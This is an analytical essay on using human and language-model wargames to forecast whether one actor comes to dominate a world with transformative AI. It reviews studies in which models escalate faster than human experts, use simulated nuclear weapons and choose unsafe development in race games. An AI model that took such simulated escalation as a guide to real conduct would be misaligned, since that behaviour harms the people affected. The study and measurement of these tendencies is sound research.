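The games also differ from recent events in how much power the US government has over companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that American teams very rarely used the Defense Production Act, which can give federal agencies control over companies in the interest of national security. They suggest that companies had become too rich and influential by then. In June, the government used existing powers to make a leading company withdraw its best products. If it could do the same to a company on the verge of superintelligence, dominance by a company acting alone would be less likely than in the games, and dominance by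 an American bloc perhaps more likely. But the withdrawal affected two commercial models for nineteen days, which is weak evidence that it could. In some games, governments also acted firmly on safety early on and then turned to other goals.

In September 2026, after a summit, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel resembles the one that players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wished they had set up before the crisis. Players in the games often opened talks but rarely kept agreements, and the announcement is comparable only to the opening of talks. No one knows yet whether the talks began early or late, because that depends on how soon transformative AI arrives.

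Three cases are too few to estimate how often the games predict correctly, especially when those cases stand out because they seem to contradict the games. A fairer test would resemble Green's. Before each year, organisers would use their games to forecast specific decisions, such as whether a leading company will delay a release by more than a month for safety reasons. They would ask people who had not played to forecast the same decisions, then score both sets of forecasts at the end of the year. If the games' forecasts were no more accurate, the games' endings would deserve little weight in any forecast.

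### How much a record of games should change a forecast

A record of games is better used to adjust a forecast made on other grounds, because the share of games that end with one dominant actor can't simply be read as a probability. The size of the adjustment depends on how much more likely the record would be in one kind of world than in another.

Suppose that someone puts the probability of single-actor dominance at 40% and then learns of a set of games that mostly ended with several powerful actors. They think such a record would be 80% likely if one actor is going to dominate the real world, and 90% likely if not. These figures are made up, but they reflect a reasonable suspicion that features such as two-year turns would produce many ties in either case. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the new probability is:

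(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.32 / 0.86 = 37%

The games lower the forecast by only three percentage points, even though most of them ended with several actors. The share itself does not appear in the formula. What matters is the ratio between 80% and 90%, and the table shows how the result changes with the first of those figures:

| Chance of this record if one actor will dominate | Chance of this record if not | Revised probability of dominance |
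|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 40% |
| 80% | 90% | 37% |
| 60% | 90% | 31% |
| 30% | 90% | 18% |

A reader who thinks the rules determine the endings should use the first row and ignore the record. The last row would suit a game whose endings depended strongly on the same things as the real outcome and whose players had already shown they could predict real decisions, but no AI race game has passed such a test.

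A second, independent record with the same 80% and 90% figures would lower the forecast further, to about 35%. The drop would be smaller if the two sets of games shared rules, facilitators or players.

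## Games played by language models

Forecasters need records of independent games, but human players produce them slowly because each game takes a group of people hours. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play the same roles much faster. An organiser can run a game hundreds of times, change one assumption while keeping the rest the same, and log every move and ending.

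War on the Rocks argues for AI players by citing the weaknesses of human ones. Human players bring biases from their careers, their physical and mental state varies from day to day, and games push them to act when a real government might do nothing. Accounting for all this with human players would take experiments too large for even a well-funded organiser to run.

Using language models as players would fix most of the record-keeping problems of the 43 Intelligence Rising games, but the models may not play as people would.

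### Players, adjudicators or both

A model playing the game receives a written briefing, a role and the game's history, and replies with its move. A model adjudicating the game receives everyone's moves and writes what happens next. People can fill any of the remaining roles. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), published in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes games in which people played alongside or against simulated characters. A few seminars at the US Army War College have used models to speed up adjudication, according to War Room (2026).

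*Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 studies of AI in wargames and sorts games by how much freedom the players and the adjudicator have. In chess, fixed rules bind both. In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate in their own words, but fixed rules decide what their moves achieve. In AI race games such as Intelligence Rising, the players and the adjudicator are both largely free. Language models add most in games like these, which older game-playing programs could not handle because those programs need a defined list of moves.

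Language models' faults are hardest to catch when models are both players and adjudicator, because fewer people are present to notice them. Matlin and colleagues list a tendency to escalate, trouble staying coherent over long games, sensitivity to small changes in instructions, and a habit of agreeing with the user. A model's stated reasons may also differ from what produced its answer. Researchers have no standard way to measure how well a model performs over a long game.

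### A game master without dice

Five human teams play Contrary Sim, the game from *Contrary Research Retreat*. They represent the American government, the Chinese leadership, the leading AI company, a safety-focused rival, and a coalition of the European Union, Britain and their allies. In each of six rounds, the teams get two minutes for open talks, two for private deals and two to write up to three secret orders in plain language. An order might be to recruit three of the leading company's senior researchers with $10 million signing bonuses. After each round, the AI game master updates four private scores for each team.

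Contrary Sim has no dice. Its game master settles uncertain questions, such as whether the researchers would accept the bonuses, without stating any odds. When a facilitator instead asks for a five or a six on a die, the players can see that the odds are one in three and dispute them.

An organiser could estimate those odds by submitting the same turn 100 times. If the recruitment succeeded in 80 of the replays, its chance of success under that game master would be about 80%. The organiser could then reword the order in plainer or more confident language and replay it to see whether better writing improves a team's chances.

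The team with the highest combined score wins, so counting winners would be a poor measure of how often one actor dominates. The European coalition's stated goal, for example, is to prevent any single actor from dominating. If it won by achieving that goal, the game would end with no dominant actor.

### Experts and simulated teams in a Taiwan Strait crisis

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison of language models and experts, gave both the same crisis. The 214 experts had backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academia and played in 48 teams. Each team advised the American president during a confrontation between a US aircraft carrier group and Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait.

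In the first move, the teams chose a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they learned that the president had used the weapon, regardless of their advice, and that a misfire had caused Chinese casualties. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training, and whether China wanted to escalate or keep the status quo, which made eight versions of the game. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated ten teams in every version, or 80 games per set-up. A single model wrote the whole team's discussion and then chose the team's actions.

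GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the game's 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9, so the newer models were further from the experts. These figures may overstate the similarity, because they count every action that showed no statistically significant difference, and 48 teams are too few to detect small differences.

The models also switched from de-escalatory to aggressive action more often than the human teams did. Among human teams that took de-escalatory action in the first move, 65% took aggressive action in the second, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o.

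In the simulated discussions, team members made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when instructed to. Describing every member as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the team's choices. An organiser could not have used these models to find out whether hawkish and dovish players produce different endings.

Later models show little sign of having closed the gap. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models, including ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3, with groups of students in four simulations. Three were geopolitical crises and the fourth was a wildfire in the United States. Students and models chose from the same menus of three to six actions. In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students between 25% and 54% of the time, depending on the model. In the second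 round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Picking at random would match the students 17% to 33% of the time, so the models did little or no better than chance in that round.

The students were not experts, however, and the study has only about one student choice for each decision, so it can't show how often two groups of students would have agreed. If they also matched only a third of the time, the models' second-round results would look much better.

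### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against one another as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers until one side won, which neither of the two studies above did. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. A formula awarded territory to the side that escalated further, in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points ended the game. Nuclear-level actions had a 5% to 15% chance of escalating further by accident.

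At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. At least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, which would strike the enemy's homeland, in 76%. The table shows how often each model reached these levels. Each model filled 14 seats, 12 against the other models and two against itself.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
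|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from the accident rule, which pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. Gemini chose its one all-out war deliberately. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model ever picked one, even when it was losing.

The senior American officials in Pauly's Cold War games, by contrast, decided against nuclear attacks. The difference may come from Payne's formula, which gives territory to the side that escalates further, or from what the models have read. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness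 to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. Panda and Reddie conclude that such games provide data about language models, not about people. Running the same crises with a formula that gave no territory for escalation would help separate the two explanations.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, and won six of eight when there was one. Its median peak on Payne's escalation scale rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) to 900 (beyond a threat of strategic attack). But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully isolate the deadline's effect.

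All 21 games produced a winner, but the rules awarded victory to whichever side was ahead when play stopped, so this does not mean that nuclear crises between two powers always leave one of them dominant. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game ran for 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling. A human facilitator might well have called that a several-actor ending.

### An AI race reduced to one choice

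In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had models play a simple AI race. Two to five companies each choose between safe development, which moves them forward one step per round, and unsafe development, which moves them one and a half. The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it has a 20% chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average.

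The company furthest ahead wins a prize, and companies that tie for the lead share it. A winner can still lose everything in an accident. The chance of an accident is the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

In two-player races, people chose the unsafe option in 56% of the first five rounds. GPT-5-nano did so in 17%, Claude Sonnet 5 in 22%, Claude Opus 5 in 33% and GPT-5.4-nano in 54%, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Some people almost always chose the safe option and others almost always chose the unsafe one, but most models each stayed within a narrow range. Even a model that matched the human average would therefore not represent the unusually cautious or reckless leaders, who may matter most to how a race ends.

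These figures describe moves, but a rough calculation shows how much the choice of model could affect the endings. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and each company chooses independently at its model's average rate. Two companies played by GPT-5-nano would then tie for first place in about 25% of races. If Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the most reckless model, played one of the companies, they would tie in about 0.1% of races, and the Gemini company would win nearly all the others. That company would keep its prize about 92% of the time if the maximum risk were 10%, but only 25% of the time if the maximum risk were 90%. Real play is less regular because models also react to their rivals. Still, choosing the models is as much a design decision as giving one team a head start.

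Unlike the models of 2024, some of these models respond to descriptions of character. In races with three to five companies, when GPT-5-nano was in the lead, it chose the unsafe option 6% of the time if its instructions described a very cautious executive and 63% of the time if they described a very bold one. Organisers can now include both cautious and bold players in a game, but the mix they choose also affects how it ends.

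*AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation* addresses the concentration of power more directly. It simulates countries and their AI laboratories, and aims to show which strategies lead to shared prosperity and which leave power in few hands. It is presented as a proof of concept with preliminary findings, so it is too early to use it to estimate how often one actor becomes dominant.

### What a thousand runs cannot correct

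Suppose that a simulator's rules and models produce a single-actor ending 70% of the time, while the real probability is 40%. The table shows what an organiser would typically see:

| Runs | Single-actor endings | Share | 95% confidence interval | Distance from the real probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 70% | 35% to 93% | 30 points |
| 100 | 70 | 70% | 60% to 79% | 30 points |
| 1,000 | 700 | 70% | 67% to 73% | 30 points |

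The confidence interval measures random error, which comes from the luck of particular runs and shrinks as the number of runs grows. The 30-point gap is bias, the difference between the simulator's long-run share and the real probability, and extra runs leave it untouched. For a simulator with a long-run share p and n independent runs, the typical size of the total error is:

√(bias² + p(1 − p)/n)

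With a bias of 0.3 and p = 0.7, the error falls only from 33 percentage points after 10 runs to 30 after 1,000. The extra runs also make the result more misleading, because the interval includes the real probability of 40% after 10 runs but excludes it after 1,000.

Using several models reduces the bias only if they err in different directions. In the study by Solopova and colleagues, the models agreed with one another slightly more than with the students. Models from different companies were probably trained on many of the same books on strategy, much as the three Intelligence Rising facilitators had spent years sharing their observations. Two models that produce the same share of single-actor endings under the same rules could therefore both be wrong in the same way, although if their shares are very different, at least one must be wrong.

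### Using machines to compare assumptions

Games played by language models are more useful for finding out which assumptions change the ending. A simulator might produce single-actor endings in 70% of runs without arms inspections and 50% with them. If both figures are 30 points too high, the real ones are 40% and 20%, and inspections still lower the share by 20 points. But if the models' habits add 30 points without inspections and only 10 with them, the real figure is 40% in both cases and inspections make no difference. The comparison is reliable only if the bias is about the same with and without inspections.

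*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) follows this approach. It compares a baseline game with versions that have more players, a fixed end point or communication between players. It does not claim that the models behave like real states or their leaders.

The Taiwan Strait experiment offers some evidence that such comparisons can work. Of the three conditions that Lamparth and colleagues varied, only China's posture affected the experts' choices. The same was true of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, even though both differed from the experts on more than half of the individual actions. GPT-3.5 also reacted to the crew's training, which had not affected the experts. The match for GPT-4 and GPT-4o is encouraging, but two of the three conditions had no effect on the experts, and a lack of effect is easier to match by accident.

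The simplified AI race gives more reason for caution. Pham and colleagues found that models differed in how they responded to a higher risk of accidents, so conclusions about whether danger makes companies careful could depend on the model used. They also tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, after replacing the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Changing the story around the game shifted the rate of unsafe play by up to 34 percentage points when P meant safe, but had no effect when Q meant safe. This model had trouble following the game. In a separate test, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Larger models may behave more consistently.

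Organisers can check for this problem by changing a detail that should not matter, such as the names of the countries, and measuring how much the share of single-actor endings changes. If new names shift it by 15 percentage points, a 10-point effect from inspections deserves little weight. Effects that are clearly larger than the shift from renaming in several models would be good candidates for testing with people. An organiser with 20 assumptions and enough money for 30 human games could use machine runs to choose the two or three most worth testing.
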